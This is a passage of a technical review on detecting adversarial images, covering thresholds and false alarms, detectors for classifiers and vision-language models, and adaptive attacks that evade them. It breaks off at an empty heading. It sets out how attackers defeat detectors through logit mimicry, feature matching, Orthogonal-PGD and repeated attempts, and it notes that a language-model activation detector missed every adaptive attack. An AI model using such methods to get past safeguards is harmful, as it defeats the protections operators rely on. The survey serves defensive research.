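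To evade a noise test, the attacker must find a region where the wrong class leads by a large margin and noise changes that margin little. In the three-class example, suppose the attacker continues until dog leads cat by 8 and noise changes that difference by only 0.5. The standardised score is then 0.4, well within the normal range for dogs. An attacker can search for such regions directly by averaging the loss over noisy copies of the image, and can also aim for logits that imitate those of clean images. Bahat and colleagues point out the limiting case, in which the attacker replaces the image with an ordinary photograph from another class. The network's answer would be as stable as for any clean image, but a person would notice the substitution. A stability test therefore protects only to the extent that the perturbation budget keeps the attacker from reaching inputs that are as stable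 under noise as clean images.

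## Thresholds, false alarms and transfer to other models

A noise test, like any other detector, needs a threshold to flag inputs, and that threshold determines how many false alarms it raises. The threshold may stop working when the images, the attacks or the protected network change.

### Setting a threshold from clean data

The usual method, which *A Few Large Shifts* also follows, is to set a threshold that only a chosen share of held-out clean scores exceed. With 99 held-out scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the highest score. A new clean input from the same source will score above it one time in 100, by the same ranking argument as in two-sample tests.

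The target false positive rate is an average over all the held-out sets the defender might have drawn. Suppose the target is 2% and the threshold is the 99th of 100 sorted scores. The actual rate then averages 2.0% but has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and about one set in 27 gives a rate above 5%. The size of the set also limits how low the target can be. The defender needs at least 9,999 clean inputs to guarantee a rate of one in 10,000.

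Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, measure how far two networks disagree about an image when one of them receives a compressed copy. They set the threshold on the test images themselves, choosing a value that all 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images passed with a margin and that still gave good results on attacked images. The lack of false alarms on the clean images therefore follows from this choice and is not an independent measurement. The threshold was 5 for CIFAR-10, 8.3 for CIFAR-100 and 8.7 for a 50-class set of ImageNet images, so a defender who reused the CIFAR-10 value on the other datasets would probably flag clean images.

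### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, the detector catches 99 of the 100 adversarial ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or about 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore only about 1%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are.

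| Adversarial share of inputs | Correct alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

Experiments often use equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, as in the top row, so a precision of 99% in a paper may fall to 1% in use. In a similar example from Zhou and colleagues, 1% of queries are adversarial, so 1,000 queries include only ten attacks, but a 5% false positive rate produces about 50 false alarms. They conclude that the false positive rate must be well below the share of adversarial inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, only about half the alarms would be correct even with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

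Few published detectors come close to that. The log-odds test had a false positive rate of 0.2% in its best CIFAR-10 result, which would still mean about 2,000 false alarms for 99 correct detections. MIAED wrongly flagged about a quarter of non-adversarial images, which would mean about 260,000 false alarms.

An operator could run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If both have the rates in the example and make independent errors, both would flag about 98 attacks and 100 clean inputs. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because several detectors tend to flag the same clean images, the ones that the network misclassifies.

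### Harmless changes in the inputs

The ranking argument fails if new clean inputs differ from the held-out ones in a way that affects the test statistic. A new camera or heavier file compression could cause such a difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD's two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images that closely resembles CIFAR-10. With batches of 50, variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and the covariance statistic flagged 7.77%, compared with 6.0% and 5.6% of ordinary clean batches. Both statistics detected every batch attacked by PGD at 4/255. They then raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged. Variance discrepancy still detected 99.93% of the attacked batches, and the covariance statistic detected 99.57%.

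They suggest replacing the test for equality with one that tolerates a stated amount of difference. To set that amount, the defender needs examples of the harmless change in advance. A higher threshold would also reduce detection more for attacks that are harder to detect than these, such as diluted batches or perturbations of 1/255.

CIFAR-10.1 is a mild change. Corrupted images can cause many more false alarms, as noisy and pixelated ones did for the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a better result for its own detector on images with Gaussian noise, with 96.43% accuracy, 0.97 precision and a true positive rate of 0.96. If half the test images were adversarial, the detector flagged about 3% of the noisy clean ones. The paper concludes that its method does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but this result covers only Gaussian noise,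 and pixelation caused more than twice as many false alarms as noise for the other detector.

Some researchers treat alarms on corrupted images as a success. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tested three models on Corrupted MNIST, whose digits people can read but ordinary classifiers often misclassify. The models almost always detected the corruption. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), the detector's scores at every level of corruption differed between images where the corruption had harmed the classifier's predictions and images where it had not. Such alarms are useful to an operator who wants to know when the classifier is unreliable, but they are false alarms to one who is looking for attackers.

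### Attacks missing from the training set

A supervised detector learns what separates clean inputs from the attacks in its training set. If two attacks raise different activations, training on only the first gives the detector no evidence that the second activation matters, so it may score the second attack as clean. This may be why one detector trained on PGD in the MIAED experiments missed nearly all Carlini-Wagner images.

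Transfer works much better between similar attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on eight. The paper scores detectors by macro-F1, which combines precision and true positive rate for each class, then averages the results over the clean and adversarial classes. The detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks, most of which are FGSM variants, but 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper describes as closer to a physical disturbance than a digital attack.

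Other recent detectors also transfer well between attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) measures properties of the image instead of a network's activations. In tests with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, its best version averaged 95.22% accuracy when the training and test attacks differed. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong detection of four other attacks, including AutoAttack, after training on PGD alone. AutoAttack is a fairly easy test of transfer from PGD, because two of its four component attacks are versions of PGD.

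*NeuroTrace* trains a detector on a mixture of attacks and then tests it on each one. This test does not show how the detector handles an unknown attack, and *NeuroTrace* calls it multi-attack robustness, not transfer. To measure transfer, it trains the detector on attacks that use the network's internals and tests it on attacks that do not, then swaps the two groups.

### Sparse features in a vision-language model

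*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) allows a more controlled comparison. Its detector, SAEgis, protects a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The attacks alter an image so that the model describes it wrongly.

SAEgis adds a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the model. This is a network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a small number of learned features. Here it has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. It learns from 500,000 ordinary samples, with no adversarial training. The defender then builds the detector as follows:

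1. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. The model divides each image into tokens, which correspond roughly to patches.
2. Score each feature on each image as its highest activation multiplied by log(1 + the number of tokens where it is active). With a peak of 2, a feature active on 9 tokens scores 4.6, and one active on 99 tokens scores 9.2.
3. Subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial images, and keep the 256 features with the largest difference.
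4. For each of 100 other clean images, count the selected features that are active on each token and average over the tokens. Set the threshold at a value that only 2% of these images exceed.

A stronger version averages the count over two layers of the image encoder and the projection layer that passes its output to the language model. The researchers also tried flagging images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, but the reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and adversarial images.

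In the comparison below, all adversarial test images come from M-Attack, a recent attack on vision-language models. The only difference is whether the defender built the detector with images from M-Attack or from an older attack, SSA-CWA. The photographs come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The simple baseline compares an image's activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images, and PIP is an earlier detector based on the model's attention patterns.

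| True positive rate on M-Attack | Built with M-Attack | Built with SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, projection layer | 87% | 4% |
| Simple baseline, three layers | 100% | 100% |
| PIP | 87% | 71% |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 95% | 35% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 100% | 99% |

The published precision implies that no detector in the table flagged more than three of the 100 clean images, so the lower detection rates reflect missed attacks, not a stricter threshold. The researchers suggest that attacks shift the projection layer's activations in different ways but leave similar fine textures, which early layers capture. After training on SSA-CWA, SAEgis caught 91% of M-Attack images using the first image-processing layer alone. With three layers, the simple baseline did as well as SAEgis, so the gain on unseen attacks here comes more from the choice of layers than from sparse features.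 Across all three datasets and both unseen attacks, the three-layer version of SAEgis detected 90% to 99% of adversarial images, though none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

Sparse features help more when the test images differ from those used for calibration. The researchers chose features and thresholds on one dataset and tested on another, switching between ordinary photographs and medical images. In two of these tests, the simple baseline on the projection layer flagged every clean image. The three-layer version of SAEgis did much better, but its published rates imply that it flagged up to 22 of 100 clean images. The single-layer version flagged 41 of 100 in its worst case. The paper presents the threshold as a way to keep false alarms at or below 2%, but the rate can rise far above that when new images do not resemble the calibration set.

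### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that uses activations can also fail when the operator replaces the classifier. The new network's layers may differ in size, and even if they don't, an activation at a given position may not respond to the same thing. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps part of the old detector and trains a new connection to it.

The old detector turns the activations from each of four stages of the network into a vector of 128 numbers. It treats the four vectors as nodes of a graph and connects them according to how similar they are. A small network then combines the nodes and connections into a probability that the image is adversarial. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train this detector on clean images and PGD images with a budget of 8/255.

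When the classifier changes, they freeze the part that processes the graph. For each stage they train a new conversion to 128 numbers and a small network R that corrects the result:

corrected node = v_new + 0.1·tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Here v_new and v_old are the new and old networks' nodes for the same image. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The old network is only a reference, and the detector's answer comes from the corrected nodes.

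The experiments covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, three changes of network, and between 1% and 100% of the training data for the new network. Each of the four attacks had a budget of 8/255 and was designed both to raise the classification loss and to make the detector label the image clean. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared GraphRectify with reusing the old detector unchanged and with training a new detector from scratch on the same data.

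| Average AUC under detector-aware attacks | Direct reuse | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Reusing a detector directly failed even between two networks of the same family. The AUC fell below 0.5, probably because the attacks lowered the detector's score, making adversarial images look cleaner than clean ones. Without its correction step, GraphRectify's AUC fell to 0.819, below that of a detector trained from scratch.

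GraphRectify's advantage over training from scratch depends on the dataset and the amount of training data. With 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.764. From 5% upwards, GraphRectify had the higher average. On SVHN it averaged 0.938 compared with 0.819, but on STL-10, which has fewer labelled images, it was ahead only with 25% or more of the data.

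The attacks may have been too weak to show how easily an attacker could evade the detector. The detector's AUC was lowest (0.836) under the single-step attack and highest (0.912) under the 100-step attack, although more steps should make evasion easier. All four attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The classifier was 9% accurate under attack, so an attacker could probably have put more weight on evasion and still fooled it on most images.

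At a fixed threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify's accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch. If clean and attacked images were equally common, its false positive rate and its rate of missed attacks would average 29%. An operator would need to set a new threshold on clean data from the new network, and might have to accept many more missed attacks to keep false alarms rare. The tests covered only changes between convolutional networks, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave vision transformers to future work. The operator must also keep running the old network alongside its replacement, because the correction needs the old network's activations for every image.

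## Attacks that take the detector into account

GraphRectify's designers gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, but an attacker can choose any weights. A detector withstands an attacker who knows about it only if no input within the perturbation budget both fools the classifier and evades the detector, or if such inputs are too hard to find. Since 2017, several groups have searched for such inputs against published detectors and have usually found them.

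### The attacker's objective

Let s(x) be the detector's test statistic, with higher values for more suspicious inputs, and let τ be its threshold. An adaptive attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) < τ, with the perturbation δ inside the budget. Most attacks search for such an input by solving

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ·s(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets the importance of evading the detector. With λ = 0, the attack reduces to the ordinary attack on the classifier. The perturbation budget does not grow when the defender adds a detector, so the same small change has to both mislead the classifier and evade the detector.

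An image can reach a high value of this objective and still be detected. Suppose λ is 1 and the detector flags scores of 2 or more. An image with a loss of 12 and a score of 5 reaches 7, but the detector flags it. An image with a loss of 3 and a score of 1 reaches only 2, but it fools both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend consistent loss functions, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. They found that several published evaluations had used inconsistent ones.

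### Why the two aims can conflict

A change that raises the classification loss often also raises the detector's score. Suppose an input has two pixel values. The loss rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the score in the direction (0.8, 0.6), each at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. A step of length 0.1 along (1, 0) raises the loss by 0.1 and the score by 0.08. A step of the same length along (0.6, −0.8) raises the loss by only 0.06 but leaves the score unchanged.

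The conflict slows this attack by 40% but doesn't stop it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves 3,071 independent directions in which a small step does not change the score. Even the strong conflict measured in *A Few Large Shifts*, with a median cosine of −0.76, would leave about 65% of each step's effect on the loss. The effect would disappear only if the two aims were directly opposed, and even then only near the current input.

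### How gradient masking hides a weakness

A gradient attack follows the slope of its objective, so it can fail when a defence makes that slope zero, erratic or misleading, even if suitable inputs exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, if a detector rounds its score to a whole number, a score of 3.4 becomes 3, and it is still 3 after a small change lowers the unrounded score to 3.3. The gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who computes gradients from the unrounded score recovers the direction, and the detector is then no stronger than it was without rounding.

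Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which activations are kept, so the loss jumps erratically. The classifier's designers had reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with training on adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%, respectively.

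Masking often leaves signs in a paper's own results. One defence that combined several classifiers kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. The cause was a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code. Tramèr and colleagues removed it and ran a more thorough search, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%. Another warning sign is an attack that gets weaker when it takes more steps, as happened in GraphRectify's tests. An adaptive attack that does no better than an oblivious one is also suspect.

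### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used versions of their own L2 attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

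The choice of loss function was often decisive. One detector was a separate network D, whose logit is positive for inputs that it considers adversarial. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding an extra class with the logit

(Z_D + 1) · max Z_F

where Z_D is the detector's logit and Z_F are the classifier's logits. If the classifier's largest logit is 6 and the detector's is 0.5, the extra class gets 9 and wins. If the detector's is −0.2, the extra class gets 4.8 and the classifier's answer stands. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network therefore handles both aims at once, with no separate weight to tune.

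This attack always succeeded. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 2.31, or to 2.26 for Grosse and colleagues' version, which adds the extra class during training. On CIFAR-10, both detectors increased the required change by less than 5%.

The ten also included Grosse and colleagues' MMD test and Feinman and colleagues' kernel density score, both of which failed on CIFAR-10.

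### Repeated attempts against AmI

AmI, Tao and colleagues' detector of adversarial examples for face recognition, compares a network's output with that of a copy altered to rely more on facial features. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) evaded it without adapting the attack's objective to the detector. The attack picked a random wrong identity, produced a high-confidence adversarial image using only the original network, and checked whether the altered copy gave the same output. If the outputs differed, the attack started again with another random identity.

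Carlini attacked AmI with an L∞ budget of 0.01, which its designers had given him privately because their paper did not state one. The attack succeeded on every image, taking a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, though it flagged 9.9% of clean ones as adversarial.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of individual attempts. That is close to the 94% average detection rate that Tao and colleagues reported. AmI fails against an attacker who can test images on a private copy of the system, but one who had to submit every attempt to the live system would typically be detected about two dozen times before succeeding.

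*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that Carlini counted only missed attacks. It also reports that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that, with different settings, it still works against this attack. That reply would be more convincing if the attacker had also repeated the search against the new settings. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be just as successful and much faster.

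### Imitating the logits of clean images

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues still caught most images from their own adaptive attack, which averaged the loss over noisy copies. Tramèr and colleagues explain why by splitting the change in the logits under noise into two parts, the predicted class's lead without noise and its lead with noise. The test measures how much that lead falls when noise is added.

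An attack that averages over noise keeps the wrong class ahead on noisy copies, but it also makes the lead without noise abnormally large. For example, if "dog" leads "cat" by 30 in the altered image and by 25 in its noisy copies, the label is stable but the lead has fallen by 5. If noise lowers the lead by 0.3 on average for clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised score is (5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 9.4. To pass the test, an altered image needs both confidence and stability under noise similar to those of clean images.

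Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built an attack that aims for both. For each class t, they averaged the logits of clean images to obtain a profile h_t, and the logits of noisy copies of those images to obtain a second profile h′_t. Their logit mimicry attack then minimises

0.25·‖z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75·‖z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖

where z gives the logits, x′ is the altered image and η is the noise. They knew every part of the system and attacked a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that reads the clean and noisy logits and learns from adversarial examples. The rates below are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale.

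| True positive rate at 5% false positives | Ordinary attack | Loss averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Network reading the same logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged a smaller share of mimicry images than of clean ones, presumably because the attack moves images toward an average profile, while real images vary around it.

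Hosseini and colleagues then trained the network on mimicry images, and it detected 62.7% of new ones at the same false positive rate. But when the attack also lowered the retrained detector's score, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 cycles of attack and retraining, the detector detected 83.1% of mimicry images but only 2.9% of those made to evade it.

They argue that a classifier's logits don't have to respond to noise in any particular way for it to label images correctly, and conclude that logits cannot reveal adversarial examples at all. That conclusion is too broad because the experiments cover only one classifier and one kind of detector, although retraining clearly did not help here.

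Tramèr and colleagues independently reached the same result, also at 8/255. Matching the logits of a single clean image from another class always fooled the classifier. The test detected 17% of the resulting adversarial images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. Adding more kinds of noise weakened the test because the defender had to loosen each threshold to keep the total false positive rate fixed. When the attack also matched the logits of noisy copies, detection fell to 0%.

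### Other detectors among the thirteen defences

Five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked include a detector. Besides the log-odds test, they are:

- a generative classifier that models how images arise from hidden variables and rejects unusual class probabilities,
- a speech detector that transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the transcript of the whole,
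- a set of detectors, one for each class, trained on adversarial examples,
- a test that flags an image if noise changes its output, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its class.

The attacker had full knowledge in every case.

| Detector | Budget | Designers' tests or baseline | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Some accuracy left even at 25/255 | Always succeeds |
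| Speech detector | None | Change of 41 without a detector | Change of 46, always succeeds |
| Class detectors with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| Class detectors acting as the classifier | 8/255 | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |
| Noise and step count, CIFAR-10 | As in the original paper | Most attacks failed at 0.1 | 0% accuracy, 0% detected |

The changes for the speech detector are medians on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. The results for the class detectors are at a false positive rate of 5%.

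The generative classifier is hard to attack as a whole because it combines three networks, four scores and random sampling. On CIFAR-10, however, all these components work on features from an ordinary network. An attack therefore only had to make an image's features match those of a clean image from another class, and every later calculation then gave the answer for that other image.

The test based on noise and step count seems harder to evade, since to pass it an image must be stable under noise but still close to a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues searched along the straight line between the original image and a confidently misclassified version, and usually found a point that met both conditions. The test's designers had tried to attack it by optimising four loss terms at once, but the gradients of those terms varied in size by several orders of magnitude.

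The class detectors, which unlike the others had been trained on attacks, resisted attack best. Their designers had tested them with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Targeting one wrong class at a time used the attack budget better. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts then lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

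The Orthogonal-PGD attack, from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, handles conflicts between the classifier's gradient and the detector's. Each step targets one of the two and removes the component of its gradient that would undo progress on the other. The paper reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of four published detection defences to 0%, with none of the attacked images detected.

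### Matching the features of clean data

Batch detectors present a different problem, since the images must look normal together. Gondara's ratio-preserving attack dealt with this by shrinking the perturbations. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, instead search for perturbations that give a whole batch the feature distribution of clean data. Their statistical indistinguishability attack minimises

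γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(clean images, altered images) + Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ + δⱼ), tⱼ)

MMDᵢ compares the altered images' activations in layer i with those of clean images that the network assigns to the chosen wrong classes, where tⱼ is the class chosen for image j. Each altered image can therefore resemble different clean images at different layers, whereas an earlier attack on NIC pulled the activations in every layer back towards those of the original image.

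An attack had to match every layer to avoid detection. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03, matching only the second-to-last layer defeated SAMMD, which uses that layer, but MMD tests on most earlier layers still detected 80% to 100% of batches of 100. Matching all layers reduced detection to 0% to 3% at every layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

The weight γ shows how far the two aims conflicted.

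| Weight γ | Images that fooled the classifier | Detection by SAMMD, batches of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At a weight of 32, SAMMD raised alarms about as often as it would on clean data, while the attack's success rate fell by three percentage points. Gao and colleagues had expected retuning the kernel on each batch to protect SAMMD, but it did not help once the features matched those of clean data. The table also shows why an attacker should try several weights, which Zhou and colleagues did not do in their own attack on USAD.

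Changing the test statistic did not improve detection. Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier to separate 300 clean images from 300 altered ones, then tested it on new images. This test detected at most 6% of batches, even though the attack had been designed against MMD. They did not test the two statistics in USAD, which are variance discrepancy and the covariance of features under noise. A difference in spread could remain after the attack, because it makes the Gaussian-kernel MMD small rather than exactly zero.

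The same images also evaded detectors that test one input at a time. The table gives each detector's false positive rate when it catches 95% of attacks, so a random detector would have a rate of 95%.

| Detector | PGD | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, Feinman and colleagues | 40% | 95% |
| Density model of each class | 34% | 92% |
| Log-odds test | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours across layers, Raghuram and colleagues | 83% | 90% |

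Some of these detectors were already weak before the adaptive attack. The PGD images used the smallest budget that still fooled the classifier almost every time, which may explain why the log-odds test did worse than in Roth and colleagues' experiments. The test also kept a little of its signal under the adaptive attack, whereas logit mimicry left none. A general attack can therefore make a detector look somewhat stronger than an attack designed for it would.

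### Detectors outside these evaluations

These evaluations date from 2017 to 2022, so they do not cover the detectors of 2025 and 2026, nor do they cover NIC and MIAED. The adaptive results described earlier for NIC, MIAED, USAD, GraphRectify and *A Few Large Shifts* all come from the detectors' own designers, so they deserve the same caution as those for the thirteen defences.

The problem also occurs in language models. In September 2026, researchers reported that an activation-based detector for these models flagged none of the adaptive attacks they tried.

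### Training a verifier on hard examples

A defender can train a detector on the inputs that evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the protected classifier fixed and apply the idea to a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first.

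For each training image with correct class y, they choose a wrong class r and search within a budget of 8/255 for an image u that minimises

L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05·G(u, r)

Here f is the protected classifier and g is the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. G is small if the image's activations resemble those of clean images of class r. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute G from up to 256 activations per class, which they select using mutual information to distinguish real members of the class from adversarial imitations. They call the typical clean values of these activations the class's signature.

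The verifier then learns to give the correct class for both clean and hard images. A further term keeps its clean predictions close to those of the protected classifier. The signatures play no part after training. At test time, the score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier predicts)

Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives that class a probability of 0.15. The score is then 0.85, and the detector flags the image if the score reaches the threshold for dogs. Each class's threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean images that the classifier assigns to that class.

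Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the verifier and four simpler detectors, including each detector's score in the objective of the attack against it. The simpler detectors use the classifier's confidence, its logits, the Mahalanobis distance or a logistic regression on activations. Each figure below is the share of successful targeted attacks that the detector accepted.

| Accepted attacks | Best simpler detector, L∞ | Verifier, L∞ of 8/255 | Verifier, L2 of 3.0 |
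|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 97.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The verifier clearly improves on the simpler detectors, but at a false positive rate of about 5% it still missed more than half of the L∞ attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 22% and 29% of PGD attacks. Results were nearly the same for two other L∞ attacks that the verifier was not trained on. All three attacks use similar gradient steps, so these results do not show how well the verifier would detect attacks that search in a different way.

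The L2 results partly reflect the size of the budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows a much larger change than any in training. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, and at full size the same change has an L2 length of about 5.2. A limit of 3.0 is stricter than that, which may be why the verifier did better on STL-10.

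Training on hard examples produced almost all of the benefit. In a single CIFAR-10 run, removing it raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. Detection improved without the signatures, which account for much of the method's complexity. Removing them lowered the share of accepted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also reduced the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

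Hosseini and colleagues' repeated retraining failed completely because their detector received only the protected classifier's logits, which the attacker could make look normal. The verifier partly succeeded because it takes the whole image as input and learns to recover the correct class, so an attacker has to change what a second, more robust network recognises. These results come from the verifier's designers, and a stronger attack could still lower them.

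### Larger changes, limited access and bigger batches

Defenders can argue that a detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says that one lesson of the 2017 survey was to use randomness to increase the change an attack needs. In most of these attacks, though, the increase was small or the attack stayed within the usual budget. Attackers needed 10% to 13% more change for the two early detectors on MNIST and 12% more for the speech detector. The speech detector chose at random how much of the recording to compare, but the attack handled this by working for three lengths at once.

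Evading NIC did take larger changes, but the attack's designers had constrained it more than necessary. The reply is more convincing when the classifier is robust. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, Kaya and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 42% of images at a budget of 0.03, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. At a budget of 0.07, the attack succeeded on 82% of images, and SAMMD detected 46% of batches. Tramèr and colleagues likewise expected logit matching to work poorly against a robust classifier, because its logits are hard to move to another class's values.

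A detector can also make attacks slower. NIC's designers needed 420 seconds per image to evade one detector, but Kaya and colleagues' method averaged about 0.6 seconds per image over 1,000 images on one ordinary graphics processor.

Attackers who lack access to the system can train a substitute and hope that images that fool it also fool the real one. Kaya and colleagues tried this with two separately trained ResNet-50 networks. Only 46% of the images fooled the second network, compared with 97% under full access. The best single layer detected 84% of batches of 100, up from 3%. However, the average over layers was only 20%, and a defender would have to know in advance which layer to use.

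Keeping a defense secret helps, but the secret may not last. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time even when a direct attack would work. Keeping only the detector secret while the classifier is public protects less. The attack on AmI needed only the original network and a yes-or-no answer from the defended system, and limiting repeated attempts would have hindered it more than hiding the detector's design.

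A defender can still test a larger batch of images, since a consistent two-sample test will eventually detect any remaining difference as the batch grows. SAMMD detected the feature-matching attack 78% of the time when it had 1,000 adversarial images to test and another 1,000 for tuning its kernel. The best single-layer test reached 27%. Both tests had needed only 50 images to detect ordinary attacks every time.

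Those batches contained only adversarial queries. Under the rule that the required batch size grows with the inverse square of the adversarial share, a batch with one adversarial query in ten would need about 100,000 test images for the same detection rate. About 10,000 of them would be adversarial, and the classifier would already have answered nearly all of those wrongly.

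## Whether detecting is easier than classifying robustly

Researchers turned to detection because it looked easier than classifying altered images correctly. A detector only has to flag an altered image, not recover its correct label. Detection is often easier against a fixed attack, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the advantage is much smaller when the attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget.

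### One attack and every attack

Showing that one attack leaves a statistical trace doesn't show that every successful perturbation within the budget leaves one. Suppose each input is a single number. Clean inputs of class A lie between 0 and 2, and those of class B between 8 and 10. A system labels these ranges correctly and flags everything else, except that a training flaw makes it accept inputs between 4 and 4.2 as B. The attacker may move an input by up to 5.

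An attack that moves every class A input to 5 always fails, because the system flags 5. The system's designers could test a million such inputs and report a true positive rate of 100%. But an attacker who moves the same inputs to 4.1 succeeds every time. The million tests gave no information about 4.1, since every one of them used an input at 5.

Image experiments have the same gap on a much larger scale. At a budget of 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. A standard attack searches a tiny part of this set, along a path that the classifier's gradient determines. The defender can fit a detector to the distribution of inputs that a fixed attack produces, but an adaptive attacker chooses that distribution after the detector is fixed. A large total variation distance for one attack therefore does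 not limit how well another can evade the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how well a detector based on Mahalanobis distance works when an attack targets it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its AUC was 0.006, so it almost always rated adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

### Turning a detector into a robust classifier

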